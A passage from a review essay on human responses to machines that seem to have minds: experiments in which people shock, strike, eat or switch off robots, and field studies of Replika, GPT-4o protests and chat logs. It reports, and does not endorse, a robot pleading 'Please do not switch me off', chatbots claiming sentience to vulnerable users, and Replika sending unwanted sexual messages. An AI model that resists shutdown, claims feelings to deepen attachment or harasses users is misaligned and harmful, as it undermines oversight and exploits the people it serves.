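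Participants who already believed that AI could feel were more likely to expect closeness with Jackie, while those who believed it could plan and think were more likely to expect inspiration. Some people may like AI more and rate everything about it higher, but that wouldn't explain why the two beliefs were linked to different aspects of companionship.

The evidence so far suggests that people can follow a machine's advice, and perhaps be polite to it, without seeing much of a mind in it. Seeing a machine as a possible companion is more closely linked to seeing a mind in it. This contrast comes from comparing very different studies, because none of these experiments measured politeness, conformity and companionship in the same people.

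### A counsellor that talks about its own pain

A chatbot can also suggest that it has a mind by talking about its feelings. Between people, sharing personal feelings usually builds closeness. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) tested with 193 South Korean students whether the same is true of an AI counsellor called Cure. Each student had one scripted session about problems such as academic stress and replied by choosing from prepared answers.

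Cure appeared either as a faceless device or as a photograph of a woman. It presented the same information as plain fact, as a painful experience someone had told it about, or as a painful experience of its own. Students then rated how close they felt to Cure on a seven-point scale.

| Cure's appearance | Plain fact | Someone else's experience | Its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
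| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Students felt closest to Cure when it described its own pain with the photograph, but when it described someone else's with the device. Trust in Cure's skill as a counsellor followed a similar pattern, though the differences between versions were not reliable for the device. A human appearance did not make students feel closer to Cure overall, and they rated the device as more authentic.

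Jang and colleagues explain the drop for the device with Gray and Wegner's idea that a machine with feelings violates people's expectations. In a separate test, 41 adults attributed more feeling to Cure when it described its own pain. So people can feel less close to a machine when it more strongly suggests that it has feelings, at least if it looks like a machine.

A simpler explanation is that students didn't believe the device. A counselling program might well have heard about a client's painful experience, but it can hardly have had one itself. The photograph may have made a claim of personal experience easier to accept. Jang's team did not ask whether students felt deceived or unsettled, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

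The peak for the device is also less certain than the rise for the photograph. The researchers removed 21 people from the group in which the peak appears, leaving 31, because many responses had arrived in a short time and looked unlike the rest. This may have been a sensible precaution against fake responses, but the study was not preregistered, and the result needs to be replicated.

### First meetings and lasting relationships

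Almost all these experiments lasted less than an hour, and most participants had never met the machine before. They are therefore good at detecting first impressions, but these may fade or grow. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. In research on robot tutors, children at first learned more than they did with ordinary teaching, but this advantage also shrank after about three weeks.

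These declines don't rule out attachment to machines. Researchers asked those participants to keep talking to the chatbot, whereas people who use a companion app for years have chosen it and can stop when they lose interest. Only two of the 46 people in Banks and Li's experiment regularly used an AI companion, so its low ratings are weak evidence of how such users feel. Evidence of long-term attachment comes mainly from people who already live with these machines.

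## Laboratory experiments in which people hurt or switch off a machine

Being polite to a computer takes almost no effort. Some researchers have set a harder test by telling people to give a machine electric shocks, switch it off, hit it with a mallet or eat it. People who refuse or become upset may be concerned for the machine, but they may also be worried about breaking it, surprised by the request or just playing along.

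### Electric shocks

Several of these experiments copy the research on obedience that the psychologist Stanley Milgram did at Yale University in the 1960s. Milgram told participants to teach word pairs to a "learner" and to punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the participants believed he did. In one version, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the highest setting, 450 volts, despite his screams. In another version, with the learner in the same room, 40% did.

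Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated the same-room version with a robot as the learner and 20 students and staff of a Dutch university as the teachers. The robot's face showed emotions, its arms shook harder as the voltage rose, and its loudspeaker played protests such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

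All 20 participants went to 450 volts. Bartneck and Hu noticed compassion for the robot but give no measure of it. They report that the experimenter's urging always overcame this compassion. They concluded that people worry less about abusing robots than about abusing other people, which limits Reeves and Nass's claim that people treat machines like people.

That conclusion is hard to doubt, but the experiment adds little detail to it. It took its comparison figures for a human victim from Milgram's work with Americans some forty years earlier instead of testing a second group in the same laboratory. Since every participant reached the top setting, we can't tell whether they would have treated a different robot better, or how much further they would have gone. With only twenty participants, there could have been no refusals by chance even if the true refusal rate were about 15%.

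In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a virtual woman as the learner. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her, life-sized, in a virtual-reality room. Another 11 met her for a few seconds and then only read her answers. In both groups she made 20 mistakes, and participants were meant to give a stronger shock after each one. In the group that could see her, she protested more and more, shouted that she wanted to stop, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. All participants knew she was a computer animation. When they asked what to do, the experimenter said it was best for the experiment to go on, but they could stop whenever they wanted.

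All 11 people in the text group gave every shock, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see and hear her. Three of the other six refused only the last shock, after she had stopped responding. The rate of 17 out of 23 is probably a little high, because Slater's team left out one person who had quit after five shocks and another who knew Milgram's work and had therefore planned to quit early.

Many of those who carried on were uncomfortable. Twelve of the 23 people in the visible group said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. The visible group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute before the lesson to 78 by the end, while the text group's ended about where it began. Near the end, the woman stared at the participant and gave no answer, which counted as a mistake under the rules. The visible group waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her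 wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again. Two people later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of research on moral choices, quotes a critic who thought the experience could traumatise people "despite its virtual nature".

Slater and colleagues concluded that people tend to respond to such a character as if she were real, even when they are certain she isn't. Their comparison can't show which of her features people responded to, because the text version had no face, voice or protests. People may need very few cues to respond this way. In a pilot, one of the three people who saw the woman without any programmed signs of pain still thought he could see her discomfort.

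In Slater's experiment with a virtual woman, the experimenter reminded participants that they could leave, while in Bartneck and Hu's experiment with a robot, the experimenter pressed them to continue. This difference may explain why some participants refused to go on hurting the woman and nobody refused to go on hurting the robot, so the refusals don't show that people care more about a virtual woman than about a robot.

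### A robot that asks to stay on

Switching a robot off does not damage it, and people switch off machines every day. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2007 experiment in which people took three times as long to switch off a robot if it had earlier made intelligent or agreeable suggestions in a game. The 2018 experiment tested whether a plea from the robot would also make people slower to switch it off.

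Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes alone with a small humanlike Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted and joked with some participants, claiming, for instance, that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept strictly to the task with the others. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

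Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Of these 14, eight said they felt sorry for the robot and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as curiosity about whether it would keep talking, or fear of doing something wrong.

Those who did switch the robot off took the following average times:

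| Earlier conversation | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty and personal | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Strictly about the task | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann's team had expected the longest delays with the chatty robot. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike machine confused people, who then needed time to make sense of it. If so, a long delay can reflect confusion rather than sympathy. A few very slow people also raised the average of 14.4 seconds considerably, since the standard deviation in that group was 15.4 seconds. The table leaves out the people who never switched the robot off, who were presumably the most reluctant. Their decision to leave it on is better evidence of concern than a delay, though 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea did switch the robot off.

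### Hammers, mallets and stories

In Bartneck and Hu's second experiment, 25 students guided a small crawling robot with a flashlight for three minutes. The experimenter then told them to "kill" it with a hammer so that it could not pass on its genes to later robots. According to Horstmann and colleagues, all of them did. Robots that followed the light badly received about three times as many blows as robots that followed it well.

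Bartneck and Hu admit that the number of blows is hard to interpret. One hard blow may be a mercy killing, while a series of light taps may be an attempt to limit the damage. They had also meant to time people's hesitation, but their camera failed to record sound for two-thirds of the participants. One student said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy." On the few usable recordings, nearly everyone giggled or laughed towards the end.

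Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, timed how long people hesitated before striking a robot. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. Some first read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the laboratory for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing.

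People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds without a story, 5.4 seconds for Frank and 6.1 seconds for the object with a past. The evidence for these differences is weak, because both only just reached significance on one-tailed tests. The effect came mainly from robots that lay still, which people hesitated over for an average of 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without. When the robot moved, the stories made no clear difference. The researchers suspected that some people found the movement too much like a cockroach's, or found such simple movements disappointing after the story.

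Participants also answered a questionnaire about empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored above the median hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for those below it. Darling and colleagues argue that empathy must therefore have played a part, since a person who only feared damaging something valuable would have no reason to be especially compassionate. The argument is good but not conclusive, because compassionate people may also care more about the laboratory's staff, and both stories suggested that the staff had kept this robot for months.

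Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people what they had been thinking while they hesitated to hit a robot. Sixty-five adults in Glasgow, aged 18 to 83, spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanlike robot 120 centimetres tall. The experimenter then handed them a metal mallet and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head once. Pepper would supposedly break without shattering, in a way that was easy to repair. Only three people refused, and the experimenter stopped the others as soon as they stood up to hit the robot.

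| What people mentioned in the interview | Number out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| Waste or needless destruction | 19 |
| Surprise at the heavy mallet | 18 |
| A connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Worry that Pepper might react | 13 |

The interviewer asked open questions, so other people may have had the same thoughts without mentioning them. Thirty-three participants spoke of Pepper as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, twice as many as reported a connection with it. People can therefore see something humanlike in a robot without becoming fond of it. The interviews also suggest that the length of the delay, which researchers use to measure sympathy, partly reflects confusion, thrift and doubts about the mallet.

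### Eating a robot that moves

In *Exploring the eating experience of a pneumatically-driven edible robot*, Nakata, Ban and colleagues (2024) had 16 Japanese students eat part of a robot. The edible part was a stick of gelatin, sugar and apple juice that swayed as air flowed in and out of two chambers inside it. Each student kept the stick in their mouth for ten seconds and then bit it off, once while it was moving and once while it was still. To avoid influencing them, the researchers called it only "a stick-like object that can be eaten".

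The students rated the moving stick much higher than the still one on a measure that combined how alive, emotional, intelligent and fresh it seemed with how guilty they felt about eating it. The word "creature" was typical of their comments on the moving stick, and "food" of their comments on the still one. Since guilt was only one of the measure's five ratings, it's unclear how much guilt itself increased.

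Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, gave a similar robot eyes, arms and a voice. In their study, 1,094 people in Japan watched two videos of the robot and only imagined having to eat it. In one video, it gave rational advice in a deep male voice. In the other, it made baby-like sounds of joy, fear and anger when someone showed it toys. As the researchers had intended, viewers saw more agency in the robot that gave advice and more experience in the baby-like one.

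If people are unwilling to harm things they see as having feelings, the baby should have caused more guilt than the adviser. But expected guilt did not clearly differ between the two, and viewers were slightly more reluctant to eat the adviser. Shimoyama's team reports no significant relationship between perceived mind and guilt, but that conclusion goes too far, because their test compared guilt's correlation with perceived agency (0.14) to its correlation with perceived experience (0.19) and found no clear difference. Both correlations are weak, but with more than a thousand people, neither is likely to be due to chance. Perceived experience accounts for less than 4% of the variation in expected guilt, and disgust at a strange new food may matter more.

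### Arousal and brain activity

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. According to Darling and colleagues, viewers had stronger physical arousal and more negative emotions than when they watched a normal video of the robot.

Two later papers emphasise different findings from what is apparently the same brain-scanning study with Pleo. Horstmann and colleagues report that activity in the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion, was similar whether the victim was a human or Pleo. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, report that violence against humans produced stronger activity in the right limbic system. Both can be true, because two responses can occur in the same brain areas but differ in strength.

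Suzuki and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while fifteen students looked at photographs of human and robot hands. Some photographs showed an injury, such as a knife cutting a finger. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful scenes produced a stronger signal than harmless ones for both human and robot hands. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, only the human hands produced a clear difference between painful and harmless scenes. But this effect did not differ significantly between human and robot hands (*p* = 0.079), so the robot hands may have had a similar effect that was too small to detect.

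In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) measured changes in blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while 39 adults looked at human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing the skin or casing. They found no significant difference between blood-flow responses to human and robot pain, although participants rated the two differently when asked how much pain they saw.

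A shared brain response does not show that people believe a robot feels pain, because these responses have other causes. The prefrontal cortex also helps people regulate their emotions and work out what others are thinking. The late EEG signal is weaker when people do not attend to the pain in a picture, and Suzuki's team sometimes asked whether the scene was painful in order to draw attention to it. The robot hand had the same basic shape as the human one, so a student could sort a cut robot finger under "painful" simply because it looks like a cut human finger.

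People also readily use the word "pain" when asked what a robot is feeling. To choose their pictures, Chin's team asked 63 people online for words describing what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common word for both the pierced robots (179 uses) and the pierced humans (167). But people were asked what the robots felt, not whether they felt anything, so many of these answers may have been figurative.

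The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that two responses are the same, since a study of 39 people can easily miss a modest difference. To link brain activity to belief, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they think the robot really felt pain, and find a stronger response in those who say yes. Including a hand that nobody thinks has feelings, such as a statue's, would also help. If cutting a marble finger produced the same signal, the signal could hardly be evidence that people believe the robot feels pain.

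### Obedience, damage, surprise and play

Obedience can explain why people go through with an act they dislike. Thirty-seven of Riddoch and Cross's 65 participants said they did not want to hit Pepper but thought the experiment required it. One said they would have refused to hit a personal robot at home if the experimenter had asked. The very high rates of compliance in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a machine without an experimenter's instructions. Horstmann's team came closest to removing this pressure by offering participants a choice and leaving the room, but participants disagreed about whether the offer was really a request.

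Fear of breaking equipment is easier to rule out in some experiments. Nobody could break the virtual woman, and a robot's off switch is meant to be pressed. But this fear could still explain the results of any experiment with a hammer or mallet, including Riddoch and Cross's, where people worried about the cost even though the experimenter had said the robot was easy to repair.

Surprise can make people pause, but it doesn't explain as well why someone would leave a robot on for the couple of minutes until the experimenter returned. Slater's experiment partly controls for surprise. The woman's failure to answer was unexpected in both groups, but participants who could see her waited three times as long. Horstmann's experiment does not control for it, because one robot did something startling and the other stayed silent. A fairer comparison would have the second robot announce something equally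 unexpected but unemotional, such as that it was installing an update.

None of these experiments rules out the possibility that participants were only playing along. Bartneck and Hu interpreted their participants' laughter as a release of tension, like the laughter Milgram had seen, but some participants may have just found the situation funny. People who spare a frightened robot may be going along with a game, as they might with a child's puppet. A faster heartbeat doesn't show otherwise, because films and games can cause one too. Slater and colleagues argue that their participants were not reacting as they would to a film, because they delayed the shocks and tried to help the woman, while film viewers know they can't affect the outcome. But video game players often try to save imaginary characters. A better test would make people give up money or time to spare a machine, because few people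 would give up much to keep up a pretence.

### What people say and what they do

Almost no research compares what people say about harming machines with what the same people do. None of these experiments asked participants beforehand whether it is wrong to hurt a machine and then tested whether their answers predicted how they treated one.

Horstmann's experiment comes closest to linking people's moral views of robots to whether they switch one off. Participants completed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale. Those with less negative attitudes hesitated longer when the robot pleaded than when it was silent, while those with more negative attitudes took about the same time either way. The attitude scores explained an additional 6% to 11% of the variation in delay, depending on the analysis. But the scale measures unease about robots, not moral views, and the researchers compared the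 scores with how long people hesitated, not with whether they left the robot on.

Other studies recorded how people felt about the act. Twelve people in Slater's visible group said they had wanted to stop, but only six did. Nearly all of Riddoch and Cross's participants stood up to hit Pepper, although most said they had not wanted to. Both teams asked about this afterwards, so people may have exaggerated their reluctance to avoid seeming cruel. In Allen and Caviola's game, participants could "harm" a chatbot for money. The researchers recorded participants' choices and their beliefs about the chatbot's capacity to suffer, but believing that a chatbot can suffer is not the same as judging it wrong to make it suffer.

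Comparisons between studies suggest that people can show either less or more concern for artificial entities than their stated views imply. Lima and colleagues found that Americans on average favoured protecting robots from cruelty, yet in laboratory experiments nearly everyone obeyed when an experimenter asked them to shock or strike one. These were different people in different countries, and someone can support such protection while thinking that an experiment justifies an exception. Slater's participants, by contrast, were certain that nobody was suffering, but many still became stressed or tried to help. A direct test would survey people with no visible link to the laboratory, then weeks later leave each of them alone with a robot, free to choose whether to harm it.

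## Observation of robots and chatbots in everyday use

Field studies give a better picture than laboratory studies of how people ordinarily treat machines. People have no experimenter to obey and can usually walk away from the machine, and some live with one for years, which no laboratory study can imitate. But field studies are worse at explaining the behaviour, because people choose their own machines, and those who are kind to them differ in many ways from those who are not.

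### Children and a robot in a shopping centre

Japanese researchers sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. Children insulted it and repeatedly blocked its path, and some kicked and punched it. According to the IEEE Spectrum article *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, these children were in unsupervised groups.

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, combined a statistical estimate of when children were likely to abuse a robot with a simulation of how pedestrians move. The robot could then predict abuse and leave before it started, which reduced abuse in the real shopping centre. The study did not reveal what the children thought they were doing.

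Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the escape system, interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot, including by touching or hitting it. Over 13 days they obtained usable interviews with 23 children. Most of these children considered the robot humanlike, and most said they had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed abusing it. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

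A child can see a robot as humanlike and still hit it. The likeness may even be part of the attraction, since a robot that reacts is more fun to provoke than an object that doesn't. But Nomura's team interviewed only children who had misbehaved, so we don't know whether children who left the robot alone saw it as more or less humanlike. A child who says a robot can "perceive" a kick may also mean only that it has sensors.

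Children do not always treat machines this way. The same magazine article describes children holding a Furby, a furry talking toy, upside down while it protested loudly. They knew it was a toy but still worried that they were hurting it. A child holding a Furby is in a very different situation from a group of friends blocking a robot, so the machines alone can't explain the contrast.

A later laboratory study, *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024), tested three ways for a robot to show anger. Only "furious anger" made children obstruct the robot less often. The children may have believed they had upset it, or the outburst may simply have startled them.

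### The destruction of hitchBOT

hitchBOT was a talking robot that could not walk and depended on strangers to give it lifts. Its Canadian creators designed it as a social experiment, with no control group and no sample in the usual sense. It travelled thousands of miles before someone beheaded it in Philadelphia in 2015, and many people then expressed sympathy for it on social media.

Wieringa and colleagues use people's reaction to the attack on hitchBOT to illustrate the harm-made mind, but nobody measured whether those people thought the robot could feel pain. They may have felt sorry for its creators, or sad that a friendly project had ended badly. The attack is also a poor guide to how people usually behave. Many strangers helped hitchBOT and perhaps only one destroyed it, yet the destruction is what most people remember.

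### Robots that people work and live with

For her doctoral research, completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, 22 of them men. Some had given their robots names or a gender, and they described frustration, anger and sadness when a robot was destroyed. They said these feelings did not affect their work, but that is hard to check from interviews, because a soldier has good reason not to admit to risking a mission for a machine. Their sadness may not have been for the robot's sake, since without a robot a person may have to approach the next bomb.

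JaYoung Sung and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, studied owners of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner through an online forum and interviews with 30 committed users. Owners named their machines, called them "he" or "she", and changed their homes to make them easier for a Roomba to clean. Naming takes little effort, and people also name boats and cars. Changing a home takes more effort, but owners may have done it just to get cleaner floors.

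Friedman's 2003 study covered posts by 182 members of three forums about the robot dog AIBO. About 60% wrote of AIBO as having mental states, and about as many described a social bond with it, but only 12% affirmed that it had moral standing. The gap suggests that many owners enjoyed AIBO's company and spoke of its moods without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

After Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs in 2014, some owners held funerals for them. *Abrupt Termination*, an essay on the loss of AI companions, cites these funerals as an early example of grief over technology. The funerals are strong evidence that owners were attached to their AIBOs, but weaker evidence that they thought the robots could suffer, because Japanese temples also hold services for old dolls and broken sewing needles.

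### Replika's change in 2023

Replika's paying users could once flirt and exchange sexual messages with their chatbot companions. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected that children could reach such content, and the company removed the feature worldwide without telling users first. The companions now replied to sexual messages with "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

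For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Software classified the tone of each post. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022.

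That comparison makes it very likely that the change caused the reaction, because the company, not the users, chose the date. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that the posts show mourning and worse mental health, but this is less clear. The software detected emotions such as sadness and anger, which people may also feel when a company takes away something they have paid for. The forums may also have attracted new, angry visitors, in which case the average user's mood changed less than the tone of the average post.

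In a separate survey, De Freitas's team asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, users rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They rated their expected disappointment at about 75 for both Replika and a favourite app. Losing Replika therefore seemed sadder than losing a useful program, but no more disappointing. However, these were only predictions about an imaginary loss.

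Some users mourned the loss of intimacy with Replika, but others had wanted less of it from the start. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes complaints from people who used Replika to talk through their problems and received unwanted sexual messages and pictures.

### The protests over GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but many of its users became attached to one of its models, GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but restored GPT-4o within days after users protested. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice.

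*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model.

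Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. These were mostly users' rights, such as a say in which model they talk to.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered the whole dispute over GPT-4o, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by reasons and demands. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. About 27,600 posts made a specific demand.

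| Demand | Share of posts making any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of humans, users or AI | 12% |
| Manage replacements fairly | 12% |

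A post could contain several demands. Only demands about rights and welfare could include concern for GPT-4o's own interests, and they appeared in about 6% of the posts that were clear enough to classify. This category also covers the rights of humans, so the share of posts that asked for anything on the model's behalf was probably smaller. The 6% figure is rough because Wu had not yet checked the sorting of demands against human judgment. Protesters may also have chosen the arguments they thought would persuade OpenAI, so someone who believed the company was killing a friend might have complained about short notice instead.

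Some protesters called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint by comparing generations of GPT models and reported that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users were reacting to some other difference, or to losing a familiar partner.

### Grief for a relationship and harm to the machine

A person who grieves for a chatbot may be grieving their own loss of comfort, a routine, or someone to tell about their day. They may instead believe that the chatbot has lost something, such as its life. Only the second belief treats the machine as a moral patient. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that Replika users called their altered companions "lobotomized", but such words do not show which loss people mean, because people also talk of killing a project or a computer program.

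People's behavior after a loss can be just as ambiguous. In the days before and after the companion app Soulmate shut down, Banks asked 58 users about the shutdown. Most described it as a metaphorical or literal death, and most copied their companion's personality to recreate it on another service. Copying it could be an attempt to save the companion's life or to get a relationship back. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught.

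Asking users directly what they believe is more informative. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Replika users reported much more love for their chatbot (6.6 against 2.4) and rated it as much more sentient (5.4 against 2.1). Yet only 28% of Replika users said that any existing AI is sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. Some Replika users evidently gave their chatbot a degree of sentience on a rating scale but would not say that sentient AI already exists.

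Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 30 of these users and found that many were deeply attached to the chatbot but doubted that it was a person. They call this "bounded personhood". One man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but still described their world as make-believe. Two other users claimed powers that few people would claim over a partner they fully believed to be conscious. One woman, heartbroken after her Replika asked for a break, erased the conversation from its memory. The other user wanted to keep the right to turn Replika off.

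*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same combination in online discussions, where people valued the emotional support while knowing it came from a machine.

Some users do see a chatbot as a person. In July 2026, new Chinese rules against services that encourage emotional dependence led two large companies to drop their companion features. The news site Sixth Tone described a user called Li who was losing a chatbot based on a video game character. She saw the chatbot as a complete person with his own emotions and pride. For someone like her, the two kinds of loss may be impossible to separate.

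### What real conversations contain

Chat logs show what people say to chatbots, not just what they say about them in posts and interviews. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. The donated histories contained about 825,000 exchanges, each a user's message and the reply. Most of the exchanges took place before the participants could have known about the study, so they are unusually good evidence of unprompted behaviour.

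According to a language model's classification, users treated ChatGPT as an adviser in 48% of exchanges, an assistant in 38% and a companion in 14%. The companion exchanges were mainly role-play and conversations about mental health. The proportion of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. But in mid-2025 such exchanges made up only 9% of the average participant's total. That is well below the 14% for all exchanges, which suggests that a few heavy users account for a large part of the companion exchanges.

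Karnam's team also reports that users "anthropomorphize" ChatGPT in 22.5% of their messages. This is weak evidence that users believe ChatGPT has a mind, because the researchers counted any message that addressed it as "you", contained "please" or used slang. "You" alone appeared in 72% of the messages they counted, and the word is hard to avoid entirely when asking a chatbot for things.

Other estimates of how often people use chatbots for companionship vary widely. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were for emotional support, advice or company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people sought emotional or social support in 80% of sessions donated by users of companion chatbots, and engaged in romantic role-play in 68%. Much of this gap comes from the difference in products, since people go to a companion app for company. Companionship was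 also more common in the donated sessions than in users' stated reasons for using the chatbots, so surveys of motives may miss some of it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting how often users treat a chatbot as conscious, but its sample is very unusual. It analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. All 19 at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. In 18 of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was sentient, and such messages made up 21% of all chatbot messages.

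Some of these users believed that machines could be victims. Many worried that a company would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and one was convinced that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI. But we can't infer from the figure of 19 out of 19 how common such beliefs are, even among people whom chatbots have harmed, because Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, and treating the chatbot as sentient was one of the signs they looked for.

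The logs are better evidence of how such conversations develop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about four times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in its next few messages. Users in these logs were therefore forming their beliefs with repeated apparent confirmation from the software.

### Who ends up in field studies

The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. According to research that Karnam and colleagues cite, about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT by July 2025. People who accepted the change without complaint had no reason to post under #keep4o. The accounts also posted about ten times each on average, and counting repeated posts gives the most committed users even more weight.

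*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a third of a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support within the previous year. Only 4% did so daily, and most used general-purpose systems. Studies of devoted Replika users describe a small part of the people who use AI this way.

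Those users may also have differed from other people before they opened the app. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users reported more depression than ChatGPT users. They were also more inclined to see human qualities in robots generally and to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit. Perhaps months with a companion had changed their views, or perhaps people who already held such views were more likely to want one. Either explanation could also account for their higher ratings of Replika's sentience. To separate the two, researchers would have to survey people before they first try a companion app and again after a year, including those who quit in the first week.

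## Opinion surveys on sentient AI

Posts under #keep4o and interviews with Replika users leave out everyone who has never become attached to a chatbot. Surveys of the general public include these people and can also cover machines that don't exist yet. The few surveys from before 2021 differed too much in wording and respondents to show a trend. Since then, one team has asked Americans the same questions five times, which makes changes in the answers easier to interpret.

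### Five waves of the AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey a year before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), it asked a new sample of US adults the same 86 questions in each wave. The samples had 1,232 people in November and December 2021, 1,169 between April and June 2023, 1,099 in November and December 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. The institute also ran two supplementary surveys with other questions, in 2023 and 2025. Their results don't belong in the same series, because a difference in wording could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

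According to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), the team recruits respondents from commercial survey panels such as Ipsos's and matches them to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. "Agreement" includes everyone who agrees somewhat, agrees or strongly agrees. The percentages exclude people who choose "no opinion", so 64% agreement means 64% of those who gave an opinion.

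In the first wave, people saw more mind in AI, and showed more moral concern for it, than the researchers had predicted in writing beforehand. Both measures rose further between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its first competitors appeared, and then fell. By 2026, people's ratings of AI's emotions and feelings had returned to their 2021 level, and moral concern had fallen below its 2021 level. The Sentience Institute favours more concern for sentient machines, so its staff would probably not have hoped for this result.

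The table compares the first and latest waves. The figures on harm come from *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media.

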